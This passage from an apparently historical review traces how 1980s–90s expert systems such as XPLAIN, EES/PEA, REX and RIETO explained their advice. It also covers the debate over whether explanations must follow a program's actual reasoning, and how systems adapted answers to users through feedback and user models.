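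In one example, the advisor asks whether the patient has a rhythm disorder called paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block. If the doctor asks why, the program replies that it is assessing the highly specific signs of digitalis toxicity, that this disorder is one of them, and that extra digitalis may cause it. If the doctor asks why again, the program says only that assessing those signs is one step in assessing digitalis toxicity. It gives no medical reason because the principle behind the higher step had no domain rationale. The automatic programmer could record a reason only where a person had put one into the principle, and elsewhere XPLAIN gave the same kind of answer as the old Advisor.

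### Questions XPLAIN could not answer

One gap in XPLAIN's justifications was the lack of reasons for its numbers. Its causal links had no strengths attached, so the Writer prompted the developer for any constant it needed. A doctor could see that the program had multiplied the dose by 0.8, but not why it had used that figure. The old Advisor had cut the dose by a quarter when calcium rose above 10, and the new one cut it by a fifth above 11. Neither program's answers give a reason for its figures. The doctor in the 1979 trials who thought the body store goal looked low would probably have wanted such a reason.

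XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions that a principle had to meet. Swartout's group had considered these computing matters that doctors would not want to hear about. He later conceded that this was not entirely correct, since whether two sensitivities add up is a medical question. A patient with both findings gets two reductions because the sensitivities add up.

XPLAIN also could not explain how much its advice mattered. Suppose that at 11 p.m. it recommends no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg. A doctor who followed this exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m. Most doctors would give the dose earlier, because digitalis stays in the body for a long time and a few hours make little difference. Swartout wanted a program that could explain how much the timing mattered. He preferred this to adding information about sleeping hours, because the program might then end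 up with more knowledge of hospital routine than of digitalis.

It could not define its terms either, so it would have been no help with the 1979 question about "stable" kidney function.

### EES and its plans

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, where he, Paris, Moore and others built a broader framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES), with money from the US military's research agency. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris wrote that the usual expert system had three basic flaws. Its rules mixed facts about the field with problem-solving methods and terminology. It had no design record, because the builder had combined general knowledge into specific rules without writing down how. Its explanations came from fixed templates, so it could not clear up a misunderstanding. The group built a separate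 text planner to address the last flaw.

Paris adds that users often know the general principles already. A doctor doesn't need to be told that a patient who is sensitive to a drug should get less of it, but may well ask why a particular laboratory value matters. To answer, a program has to show how the principle makes that value relevant.

EES stores principles as plans. Each plan has a capability description, which states what the plan can achieve, and a method, which is a sequence of steps. Facts and definitions are in a separate domain model, organised as a hierarchy from general concepts to particular ones. Goals and capability descriptions both use concepts from that hierarchy, so the system can work out that a plan for a general job also covers a particular case.

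A program writer, the counterpart of XPLAIN's Writer, starts with a general goal, looks for a plan that can achieve it, and specialises that plan to the case. For example, a plan to diagnose a faulty component fits the goal of diagnosing a faulty DECServer, a piece of network equipment, so the program writer replaces "component" with "DECServer" throughout the plan's method.

If no plan fits, the program writer tries to reformulate the goal, which means replacing it with an equivalent goal, or set of goals, for which a plan might exist. It can do this in three ways:

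- **Covering.** It splits the goal into smaller goals that together cover all of the original.
- **Individualization.** It turns a goal about a set into one goal for each member. Evaluating the symptoms becomes evaluating this symptom, then that one.
- **Redescription.** It uses a definition in the domain model to express the goal in other terms.

The program writer records each specialisation and reformulation, along with the facts it used. This design record is a tree much like XPLAIN's, but it includes every change of wording between a general goal and a specific action.

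### Why replace SETQ with SETF?

The group's main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which recommends style improvements to programs written in Common Lisp, a version of the language used for MYCIN. PEA does not analyze what a program is for. It asks whether the user wants better readability, maintainability or both, and then suggests replacements for particular pieces of code.

One suggestion is to replace `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)`. Both commands store 1 in the variable x. SETQ works only on simple variables like x, while SETF can also store a value in other places, such as an item in a list.

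A conventional expert system would need just a rule to replace SETQ with SETF. PEA's program writer derives the replacement from the goal of enhancing maintainability:

| Goal | What the program writer does | Knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Enhance maintainability | Specialises a general plan for enhancing any characteristic of a program | Maintainability is a kind of characteristic |
| Apply transformations that enhance maintainability | Finds no plan, so makes a covering reformulation | Every transformation is either local or distributed |
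| Apply local transformations that enhance maintainability | Finds no plan, so makes a redescription reformulation | Such a transformation replaces something with a construct that has a more general use |
| Apply local transformations whose replacement has a more general use | Finds no plan for a whole set, so makes an individualization reformulation | The members of the set include SETQ-to-SETF and REPLACA-to-SETF |
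| Apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation | Finds a plan that goes through the code and makes the replacement wherever it fits | SETQ is the old construct and SETF is the new one |

A transformation is local if the system can tell from a single expression whether it applies. Distributed transformations depend on several places in the program and need a different search method, which is why the program writer separates the two. (REPLACA is another Lisp command, which changes the first item of a pair.)

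After PEA recommends SETF, the user can ask why. PEA replies that it is trying to make the program more maintainable by applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that SETQ-to-SETF is one of them. The reply comes from the upper part of the design record and the action at the bottom. It is accurate but nearly circular, and a user could reasonably ask why again.

PEA answers the next "why?" from the program writer's record of how it reworded its goal. The program writer had redescribed transformations that enhance maintainability as those in which the replacement has a more general use than the original. SETF has a more general use than SETQ because it can assign a value to any generalized variable, while SETQ can assign one only to a simple variable. Without that record, PEA could not have connected "maintainability" to "more general".

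Neither answer includes the covering and individualization steps. They are in the record, but knowing that the system handles local transformations separately does little to help a user judge whether the advice is sound. EES, like NEOMYCIN, stored every step and so needed a way to choose which ones to present. In EES, the text planner made that choice.

### Defining a term

The second reply uses a term that many programmers would not know, so the user asks, "What is a generalized-variable?" PEA answers from the domain model. Simple variables are storage locations named by symbols. With a generalized variable, a programmer can also refer to the location through an accessor function, which is a function that retrieves something from a structure.

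*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes how the program builds such a definition. It looks up the concept's class, here "storage location", and then the attribute that sets the concept apart, which is how programs name it. PEA keeps a model of what the user knows, and can add the definition without being asked if it is about to use a term missing from that model.

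PEA's definitions come from the same concepts that the program writer used to derive the advice, whereas a hand-written glossary would have been canned text. If a builder changed the concept of a generalized variable, the explanation would change with it.

Paris points out that experts need definitions just as novices do, but for a different purpose. An expert may want to check that the system uses a term as he or she does. EES could have settled the question about "stable" kidney function only if the builder had put a definition of "stable" into the domain model, because it could not work one out itself.

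### Other fields

The group and its partners tried EES in areas other than programming advice. Moore and Paris list expert systems for diagnosing faults in a space station, for diagnosing faults in local area networks, and for helping physicians prescribe treatment in a cardiac intensive care unit. The Digital Equipment Corporation collaborated on the network system and Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles on the cardiac one. Robert Kass, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, also used EES for a thesis project.

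Moore and Paris report that they could reuse many of their explanation strategies across these fields, including those for justifying an action, defining a term and describing a general method. This is better evidence of generality than there was for XPLAIN. Swartout had expected its principles for anticipating toxicity to work for other drugs, given a new domain model, but he tried only digitalis. But Paris calls the network and cardiac systems prototypes, and describes PEA and the rest as "demonstration-size". None of them was on the scale of MYCIN, which had hundreds of rules and was regularly developed over several years.

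### The price of writing everything down

The SETQ example gives some idea of the work involved. One conventional rule would have produced the same advice, but to derive it the builders had to write general plans and a set of definitions. Paris lists eleven of the facts in PEA's domain model, and some are so basic that no human adviser would think to mention them, such as that a program belongs to a user and can be taken apart. The builders had to write all of this in a formal language, with concepts that fit together well enough for the program writer to match them.

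Some of this work saves work later. REPLACA-to-SETF uses most of the same knowledge as SETQ-to-SETF, and a builder who adds another such transformation can rerun the program writer instead of searching old rules for conflicts. XPLAIN used its model of what extra digitalis does both to predict poisoning and to recognise it. The savings depend on how many pieces of advice share the same reasons, and in a small system with a few unrelated rules they would probably never make up for the extra work.

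The other objection was that automatic programming was too hard. Swartout had thought so too, and had originally planned to have people write the design record by hand, next to the code. As he worked, he came to believe that a system with enough knowledge to explain a program from an understanding of it would need little more to write the program. Both jobs depend on representing the same facts and principles, so solving one makes the other much easier. In 1981 he called this a conjecture that "still awaits a final resolution", because automatic programming had other unsolved problems. Two years later he added that, if the conjecture was right, nobody was likely to find an easier way than automatic programming to produce explanations based on an understanding of the program.

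XPLAIN supports the conjecture only in part. It wrote working code, but Swartout had deliberately left out several of the hard problems, including choosing between implementations, recovering from a dead end, and making the code efficient. The rewritten advisor also still lacked the routines for judging whether the patient was improving and the model of how the body removes the drug. Swartout expected these to take a fair amount of programming but to raise no major conceptual difficulty.

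He also considered the opposite approach, a program that would analyse finished code and infer the principles behind it. Such a program could explain code that nobody had designed with explanation in mind. But it would need a domain model and a set of principles as large as XPLAIN's, and a single piece of code might fit several reasons. He thought that once the knowledge existed, it was easier to write the program from it.

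XPLAIN let builders code some sections of a program by hand and generate the rest automatically. It could translate the hand-coded sections into English, as the old Advisor did, but it could not justify them. There could be many such sections, since the physicians Clancey interviewed often could not justify a rule. An automatic programmer cannot derive such a rule from principles, so a builder has to code it by hand or enter it in the domain model as a bare fact.

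### A reason that the user can reject

Even a derived recommendation rests on something the builders simply asserted. In PEA, a definition in the domain model links general constructs to maintainable code. The model also lists SETQ-to-SETF as a transformation that enhances maintainability, so the builders had already decided that the replacement was a good idea. For the user, PEA adds the definition behind that decision.

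Paris acknowledges in a footnote that some readers may not think SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that seeing the rationale matters most in such cases. A Lisp programmer who gets only the rule can obey it or ignore it, but one who asks PEA "why?" twice learns that the advice depends on preferring the more general command. That programmer may reasonably decide that SETQ is clearer when x is a simple variable and will stay one.

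## Must an explanation follow the program's actual reasoning?

PEA could explain its preference for SETF because its program writer had recorded how it derived the advice. A builder could have avoided much of that work by writing a separate program to find a good argument for SETF, even if that argument had played no part in producing the advice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether such an argument would be an acceptable explanation.

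### The case for fidelity

Moore and Paris, who both worked on EES, put fidelity first among their requirements for an explanation program. They argue that people will trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the program must generate its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. Like Swartout before them, they rule out templates and canned text, which can become inconsistent with the system.

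Generating text from the system's own knowledge does not quite ensure fidelity. The explanation then contains only statements the system holds, but the system may not have used them in this case. EES closed this gap by also keeping a design record and a trace of each run.

Moore and Paris based their nine requirements on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience of building systems:

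| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches the system's knowledge and reasoning |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | The program can draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and the record of the run, and can choose among them |
| Naturalness | Each explanation, and the dialogue as a whole, is coherent and follows normal patterns of human discourse |
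| Responsiveness | The program can answer follow-up questions or offer another explanation |
| Flexibility | It has several ways to answer the same question |
| Sensitivity | Its answers take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem and the earlier dialogue |
| Extensibility | Builders can easily add new types of question and new ways of answering |
| Portability | The general strategies work in any field, and builders can add special ones |
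| Adaptive capabilities | The program can change its strategies and learn new ones from experience |

A program could meet most of the other eight requirements with explanations that had nothing to do with its reasoning. Swartout and Moore's chapter in the 1993 collection on second-generation systems also puts fidelity first, in a shorter list of five criteria. The other four are that users can understand the explanations, that the system contains enough knowledge to answer their questions, that the explanation facility adds little to the work of building the system, and that it does not slow the system down. EES did badly on the fourth of the five, because it added a lot of work.

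### Explaining after the event

Michael Wick and William Thompson argued in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) that existing explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they offered little more than a trace of its reasoning. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganise that reasoning substantially and add information to support the result.

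Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compares this with how human experts explain themselves. Experts cannot remember many of the details of how they solved a problem, so they piece together an account from partial memory and other knowledge, such as what the textbooks teach. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. He calls the steps that produced the answer the line of reasoning, and the account given afterwards the line of explanation.

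An expert who reconstructs an explanation may give a reason that played no part in the decision. The physicians Clancey interviewed often struggled to justify rules they followed every day, so a fluent justification from one of them would not have shown how that physician reasoned.

Wick and Thompson tried the idea in a prototype called REX, which they described in a 1992 article. From the accounts by Lacave and Díez and others, it worked roughly like this:

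1. The expert system solves the problem in its usual way, and REX collects a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explanation should take into account.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge of the field, which is mostly about causes, for a chain that leads from the data of the case to the conclusion the expert system reached.
4. Another module puts the chain into English.

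REX's knowledge is completely separate from the expert system's, so the expert system's builders do not have to change anything. The two share the data, the conclusion and whatever clues pass the filter. According to *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993), REX can vary how closely the explanation follows the trace to suit different audiences. An engineer might want to see most of the clues, and a doctor very few.

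Suppose someone attached an explainer like this to MYCIN. In the consultation about J. Smith, MYCIN's answers to WHY ran in reverse causal order. The new explainer could start with the steroids and end with the infection. A student would learn more medicine from it, but wouldn't learn why MYCIN had asked its general question first.

### A lathe plan explained without a trace

Kühn and Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, went further than REX with RIETO, a tool that never reads a trace. It explains plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. In their example, seven cuts turn a cylinder into a drive shaft, and the plan specifies the tool, speed, depth and feed (how far the tool advances per turn) for each cut.

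When a user asks why the plan contains a certain value, such as a cutting speed, RIETO takes these steps:

1. It collects every rule that draws a conclusion about cutting speed, including rules that recommend a different value.
2. It keeps the rules whose conditions hold for this workpiece.
3. It keeps those whose whole conclusion agrees with the plan. One rule about rough-cutting cast iron limits both speed and feed, so RIETO will not use it to defend the speed if the feed is over the limit.
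4. It displays the rule that fits the case most specifically.

In a sample session, the user asks why the tool's insert (its cutting tip) has size 15. RIETO displays a rule recommending a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asks why the rule is valid and where it came from. RIETO answers the second question with the title of a basic textbook. The reasons it gives for its rules are passages that the builders stored while collecting the knowledge, so they have the usual weaknesses of canned text.

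RIETO can also identify weaknesses in the plan. If no applicable rule supports a value, it reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that favour another. The user can propose a different value and ask "Why not?", and if all the applicable evidence favours the proposal, RIETO reports that the user's value is better. A trace would not reveal this if the planning program had never consulted those rules. But RIETO has no "How?" question, because it has no trace of how the program made the plan.

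### Does a reconstruction deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk themselves raise the objection that a convincing explanation seems of little use if nothing guarantees that the program applied the knowledge in it, or will apply it to similar problems in future. They fully accept this objection for developers, who need a trace to check that the program uses its knowledge correctly.

They think end users mainly need an accurate view of how good the plan is. They imagine three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the program produced, and the one the explainer's arguments support most strongly. The difference between the second and third matters less to the user than how far each is from the best plan. They also expect the explainer's choice to be better than the program's, because the explainer can concentrate on one detail, while the program probably had to ignore some relevant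 knowledge to find any plan at all. They offer no test of this.

The argument is reasonable for someone judging a single plan, but it does not help a user decide how far to rely on the program in future, which was the other half of the objection. RIETO is also less neutral than the argument requires. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the third step biases answers to "Why?" towards the given plan. If one rule supports the cutting speed and another contradicts it, the user sees only the supporting rule unless they ask "Why not?" or request all the relevant rules. Since RIETO and the planner use the same knowledge base, a wrong rule could cause errors in both the plan and the explanation.

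The old Digitalis Advisor's mistake about myxedema is a harder case. A reconstructive explainer with sound medical knowledge could have justified the smaller dose by saying that the kidneys remove the drug more slowly. The doctor would have read a correct medical argument and had no reason to suspect that the program had put the condition in the wrong part of its calculation.

The program's explanation showed the wrong category, but Swartout's group noticed the mistake only while building XPLAIN. A faithful explanation may contain evidence of an error that readers miss.

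Southwick suggests judging an explanation by whether it enables users to act on a conclusion or refute it, since they must understand the conclusion well enough to take responsibility for acting on it. Both kinds of explanation can fail this standard, and some explanations only make users feel happy with the result. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, similarly warn that justifications can deceive. For example, the claim that a system was built with input from the best physicians in the country may persuade a hospital to adopt it, but a doctor learns nothing from that claim about the system's limitations.

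Some later writers have not insisted on strict accuracy. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, a 2018 paper, requires explanations to be only sufficiently accurate and truthful, because some accuracy may be worth giving up for clarity. It also requires users to feel that their search for an explanation has succeeded. A reconstruction can easily give users that feeling, even when the program reached its answer another way.

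### Which purposes need fidelity?

The importance of fidelity depends on what the user wants to do with the explanation:

| Purpose | Better suited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in the program | Trace | Only a record of the run shows which rule went wrong |
| Teaching the subject | Reconstruction from sound knowledge | Students need correct causes in a sensible order, without the program's shortcuts |
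| Teaching the program's strategy | Explanation taken from the reasoning | The strategy is what the student is meant to learn, as in NEOMYCIN |
| Checking one piece of advice | Reconstruction that includes contrary evidence | The user needs to know whether the advice is good, however the program reached it |
| Deciding how far to rely on the program | Explanation taken from the reasoning | The user has to predict what the program will do in other cases |

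A doctor using MYCIN could have had the last two purposes in the same consultation. A program could serve both by giving an account of its own reasoning and a separate reconstruction, with each labelled as such.

### What the two sides conceded

Supporters of reconstruction did not claim that it should replace traces everywhere. Wick limits his case for it to "some classes of user" and writes that it raises difficult issues. But he also suggests that if a program's strategy is too complicated for users, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand. A user who thought the substitute was the program's own strategy would be misled about how the program worked.

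Wick also proposes a use for reconstruction in which differences from the original reasoning are an advantage. If a program had learned rules from experience, an explainer that tried to justify them might find exceptions that the learning process had missed. The program could then change its approach, much as people sometimes notice a mistake while explaining a problem to a colleague.

The EES group did not want explanations to simply replay the program's reasoning. PEA left out steps that would not help the user, and to persuade a user to adopt SETF, it chose from many differences between the two commands the one that affected maintainability. Paris also wrote a 1988 paper with Wick and Thompson on the difference between the line of reasoning and the line of explanation. Wick reports that participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly about whether explanation was a primary task,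 on the same level as solving the problem, but that most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed it was. Researchers still disagreed about whether an explanation could include reasons that had played no part in producing the advice.

### Filling in the explanation as the program reasons

*A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) criticised both approaches on practical grounds. Builders of expert systems had been slow to adopt frameworks like EES, which required a lot of abstract knowledge that did not help the system do its main job. REX left the expert system unchanged but had to repeat much of that system's reasoning to find a causal chain.

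One proposal adds a second representation of the subject, designed only for explanation, which the expert system fills in while it reasons. A specialist in communication designs it, so the expert who writes the rules does not have to think about explanations. This approach was tried in the Security Assistant, a program that helps software engineers protect valuable data.

In one example, the program recommends security measures at a site called Ramstein to stop someone substituting a data file. It explains that the measures prevent illegal local login, which may enable illegal access. Illegal access may let someone modify the file directly, which may cause substitution. The program creates these links as it reasons, so it doesn't have to search for a plausible chain afterwards.

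The links in the explanation are simpler than the ones the program reasons with. In the program's rules, "prevent" connects five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. In the explanation, "prevent" connects only a defence and a kind of damage. This version is easier to read, but it leaves out what could make the defence fail.

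Whether this omission reduces fidelity depends on how fidelity is defined. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, combines correctness and completeness into a single criterion of fidelity, so leaving things out reduces fidelity. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats the omission of secondary factors as a loss of completeness only, provided that the rest of the explanation is still true of whatever it is supposed to match.

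That paper also distinguishes explanations that accompany a model's decision, which must match the model's decision logic, from explanations that stand alone, which must match the evidence and knowledge they draw on. RIETO fails the first standard when it explains the planning program's work. But it can also explain a plan that a human expert drew up, and then the knowledge base is the only standard available because there is no program's reasoning to match.

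## How did a program answer a user who had not understood?

Expert systems of the 1980s had little to offer a user who could not follow an explanation. Paris describes their answers as "one-shot" because a program had no other version to give if the first one made no sense to the user. In MYCIN, typing WHY again brought up the next rule rather than a clearer account of the first.

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, argued that explaining is a dialogue between an adviser and someone who wants advice. Their program gave an answer, waited for the user's reaction and used it to decide what to explain next. They worked within EES, whose knowledge bases supplied the content, and added a record of what each sentence in an answer was for.

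### How people ask for help

Moore and her colleagues started from real conversations. In *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, Moore and Paris list three sources: transcripts of computer users writing to operators, records of programmers using a mock version of the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), and tapes of first-year computer science students talking to teaching assistants in office hours.

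In one of the tapes, a student cannot write a C procedure that swaps two values. The teacher explains that the procedure needs the variables' addresses. The student asks "Why?" and then "How come?", and the teacher replies that C is call-by-value, which means that a procedure works on a copy of whatever it receives. The student then asks what call-by-value is, although the teacher has just defined it.

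The teacher makes up an example instead of repeating the definition. A variable V holds 3, and a procedure copies the 3 into its own variable A and adds 1, so A is now 4 but V is still 3. Moore and Paris think it is sensible to give the definition first and then an example. A general definition covers many cases in a few words, if the listener understands it. An example is easier to follow but leaves the listener to work out the general rule. The teacher has to remember that she has already tried the definition in order to switch to an example.

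*Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) includes a discussion between a teacher and another student about a calculator program that has to store operators such as plus and minus. The teacher suggests giving each operator a number, and the student confuses these numbers with the operators' precedence, the order in which the calculator should apply them. After a correction, the student says only "Oh... uh... uh...", which gives the teacher even less information than the earlier student did. The teacher then describes another way to write the program.

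Moore and Paris conclude that experts do not begin with a detailed and correct picture of the listener. A teacher who had one would have given the fuller explanation the first time. Experts succeed anyway because the listener keeps reacting. Moore and Paris also write that people seeking advice often ask follow-up questions, though they give no figures.

### Planning an answer

The program produces an explanation in six steps:

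1. It posts a goal that describes the effect the answer should have on the user, such as knowing a concept, believing a fact or wanting to do something.
2. It searches a library for strategies that can achieve the goal. Each strategy has a main point, conditions for its use and sometimes supporting points.
3. It checks the conditions against the knowledge in EES, the history of the conversation and the user model, a stored set of assumptions about what the user knows and wants.
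4. It scores the remaining strategies and picks the best.
5. It turns the strategy's points into new goals and repeats the process until every goal is a single act, such as informing or recommending. A separate program puts these acts into English.
6. It stores the whole tree of goals, called a text plan, together with the strategies it passed over and anything it had to assume about the user.

The text plan is a design record for an explanation, just as EES keeps a design record for the expert system itself.

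In step 3, conditions about the subject must hold, because the builders take the knowledge base to be correct. If a condition about the user fails, the program can still use the strategy and record that it made an assumption, since the user model may be incomplete.

Step 4 uses five measures: how many assumptions the strategy needs, how many concepts known to the user it mentions, how many of its concepts have already come up, how specific it is and how much text it produces. The program scales each measure to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

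total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

A weight of −0.9 on the first measure would make the program strongly avoid strategies that need assumptions. The builders set all the weights by hand.

### The plan behind one "Why?"

For example, a user asks PEA for a program that is easier to read and maintain, and PEA recommends replacing `(setq x 1)` with `(setf x 1)`. The user types "Why?" Because the question comes straight after a recommendation, PEA treats it as a sign that the user is not yet convinced, and posts the goal of persuading the user to make the change.

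One way to persuade a user is to connect an action to a goal the user already has. According to the user model, the user shares two of the goals that led to the recommendation: enhancing the program and enhancing its maintainability. PEA chooses maintainability because it is more specific, so the explanation can skip reasoning the user already accepts.

The finished text plan has four main parts:

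| What the part is for | What PEA tells the user |
|---|---|
| Remind the user of the shared goal | PEA is trying to make the program more maintainable |
| Give the means | It does so by applying transformations that enhance maintainability |
| Make the user know what these are | In such a transformation, the right-hand side has a more general use than the left-hand side |
| Make the user believe that this change is one of them | SETF can assign a value to any generalized variable, but SETQ only to a simple variable |

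In the exchange described earlier, PEA spread this content over two answers. Here it gives everything in one.

The last row contains the term "generalized variable", which is not in the user model. In verbose mode, PEA defines such a term immediately. In terse mode, which this example uses, it includes the term without a definition, records the assumption that the user knows it, and waits for the user's response.

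### Answering "Huh?"

The user replies, "Huh?" PEA cannot get anything from the word itself, so it examines the text plan behind its last answer:

1. If the plan contains an assumption about the user, PEA treats that assumption as the likely cause of the trouble and posts a goal to make it true.
2. If there are no assumptions, PEA concludes that the answer as a whole failed and tries a different strategy.
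3. If no strategies are left, it displays a menu of follow-up questions that it can answer.

In this case PEA finds the assumption about generalized variables and sets out to explain the term. Three strategies are available. None of them needs a new assumption, so the number of familiar concepts decides the matter, with the other measures assumed equal:

| Strategy | Familiar concepts it uses | Score |
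|---|---|---|
| Name the larger class and what sets the concept apart | Storage location, access function | 2/4 |
| Start from a familiar special case and generalise | Storage location, simple variable, symbol, access function | 4/4 |
| Give examples | The two halves of a Lisp pair | 2/4 |

PEA therefore starts from simple variables and generalises, arriving at the same definition as in the earlier exchange. The user types "Huh?" again. This time the plan contains no assumptions, so PEA replans the whole answer. It has a rule that examples should follow a failed description of a concept, and its new answer gives the two halves of a Lisp pair as examples of generalized variables. The C teacher also moved from a general account to an example.

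PEA's diagnosis of the first "Huh?" is still a guess. The user may have been confused by the sentence about the right-hand side's more general use, which is harder to read than the one about variables. PEA had recorded no assumption there, so it would not check that sentence. The method also fails if the user model wrongly lists "generalized variable" as known, because PEA would then have no assumption to check and would have to try another strategy for the whole explanation or show the menu.

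### Why the program stores its purposes

Researchers could already produce paragraphs more simply with schemas, which were standard patterns such as giving an object's class, then its attributes, then an example. McKeown's TEXT system used them to describe items in a naval database. Moore and Paris wrote a schema for the SETQ advice that recommended the change, contrasted the two commands and defined the unfamiliar term. This schema would produce much the same text as a text plan.

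But the schema doesn't record that the contrast is there to persuade the user, or that the definition is there to teach a term. A program using it would have a record of only its overall aim. If the user said "Huh?", the program could start again with a different schema, but it could not repair one part.

The stored plans also help with other reactions. In a 1989 paper, also called *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, PEA defines "generalized variable" in its recommendation, but the user still asks what one is. PEA answers with examples, such as an element of an array, instead of repeating the definition.

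In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) describe a program that let users highlight part of an explanation with a pointer and choose from a menu of questions about it. The program did not have to work out from typed English which words a question referred to, but it depended on the text plan, which linked the highlighted words to their purpose.

Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which taught students about simple electrical circuits, handled interruptions differently. As Moore and Paris describe it, EDGE outlined a long explanation, then paused after every sentence for the student to react. If the student asked about a topic that came later in the plan, EDGE could reply that it would get to it in a moment. This suits a lesson, where the material is known in advance. In a consultation, the user decides what needs explaining, so the program must be able to return to any earlier answer.

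### Fitting the first answer to the user

Before the reactive approach, most researchers in this area tried to improve the first answer by adapting it to the user. MYCIN's users could put a number after WHY to choose how much reasoning an answer covered, but they seldom did, according to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981). Wallis and Shortliffe thought the program should make that choice itself.

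Their prototype, built at Stanford, held medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects. The builders rated each concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, an explanation included concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and two points above it. A request for more detail raised the upper limit by two points. The program always mentioned the first and last concepts in a chain, and added any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.

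When a user asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, the answer depended on these settings:

| User's setting | Complexity range | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise 3 | 3–5 | Overactive glands → high blood calcium → stones |
| Expertise 3, more detail | 3–7 | Overactive glands → bone breakdown → high blood calcium → more calcium in the urine → stones |
| Expertise 6 | 6–8 | Overactive glands → more active bone-dissolving cells → bone breakdown → high blood calcium → more calcium in the urine → stones |

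High blood calcium is too simple a concept for the range in the last row, but it appears there because its importance is 8, two points above the user's expertise.

The prototype also explained why some inferences were uncertain, whereas MYCIN would have shown only a certainty factor. In one example, the user asks why a raised level of bilirubin (a pigment from broken-down blood cells) in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus is losing red cells. The program explains how the pigment gets from the fetus into the fluid. It adds that the inference is less certain than the causal link, because the mother's blood could have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test.

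Wallis and Shortliffe concentrated on matching answers to the user's expertise and did not address dialogue or the correction of wrong estimates of that expertise. The program had no English interface, so users typed their questions in a fixed format. A single number for expertise is crude, since a physician may know a lot about kidneys and little about glands. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different areas, which the program would update during the conversation.

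### Leaving out what the user knows

Weiner's BLAH (1980) adapted its explanations by leaving out what the user presumably knew already. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), BLAH kept two views of its knowledge base, one for the system and one for the user. It deleted everything in the user's view from the trace of its reasoning, broke the rest into smaller explanations with linking phrases, and turned the result into English. Users could also ask why it preferred one recommendation to another. The rules for arranging the text came from studies of how people explain things to each other. For instance, BLAH gave the differences between two options before the similarities, as people do.

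Deleting known facts from an explanation works only if the program is right about what the user knows. In Gilbert's example, an adviser infers P from A, B, C and D, believes that the listener lacks only D, and so says "P because of D". But the listener already knows D and lacks A, so the explanation supplies nothing new. The listener may guess A. If not, the listener has to ask why again, and the adviser learns that the listener needed something the adviser had deleted.

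### Working out what the user knows

Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, tried to build a user model by "eavesdropping" on the consultation. Their program, GUMAC, applied general rules about cooperative conversation that they had developed from transcripts of a Philadelphia radio programme where callers asked for financial advice.

In their main example, a man wants to know how to invest $10,000. When the adviser program asks about his current investments and income, GUMAC draws conclusions from his answers:

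- He mentions a Treasury bill at 7½% interest, so he knows what Treasury bills and interest rates are.
- He mentions a savings account, a checking account and a certificate of deposit, so he knows the general category of bank securities.
- He answers a question about his yearly income with his salary, his wife's salary and their investment income, so he knows what goes into the figure.

The program recommends growth stocks. If the user asks why, the explanation can leave out how the program worked out the income he needs, how quickly he might need his money and how much risk he can accept, because GUMAC has inferred that he knows all this.

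The conclusion about risk is doubtful, because a person can list his income and debts without knowing how an adviser turns them into a level of risk. Kass and Finin accept that the rules lead to mistakes, and treat the conclusions as defaults to be dropped when contrary evidence appears. The example was also partly simulated, since they translated the English sentences into the program's internal language by hand.

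### Can feedback make up for a poor user model?

Moore and Paris accepted user models, and PEA used one. PEA started with ten assumptions about every user, such as that they knew what a program is, and then read the user's code. If the code contained SETQ, PEA recorded that the user knew SETQ, assignment, values and simple variables. It did so even if the user had used SETQ wrongly or copied it without understanding it.

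They argued that such errors matter much less when the user can react. Writing a detailed model of every user by hand takes too long, and Karen Spärck Jones had questioned whether a program could acquire one automatically. Human experts manage without one by starting from a rough stereotype and changing it when the listener's reactions do not fit. A program that can recover from a failed explanation can likewise start with an incomplete model and use the user's follow-up questions to improve it.

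Gilbert, who was sceptical of detailed user models, reached a similar position. A typical session with a computer gives too little evidence to distinguish more than a few crude types of user. An easier alternative is to assume that the listener knows everything needed and wait for a question, which Gilbert thinks is what people mostly do in conversation. PEA's terse mode works in much the same way.

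But feedback helps only if users give it. Gilbert reports that explanation is pervasive in conversations between people but seems to be rare in studies of people using computers, even when a hidden person played the computer. Users may not expect useful explanations from a computer, or may find the situation too strange for ordinary conversation. They may also have learned that the explanations are poor, in which case better ones would lead them to ask more questions. The studies do not show which reason matters most.

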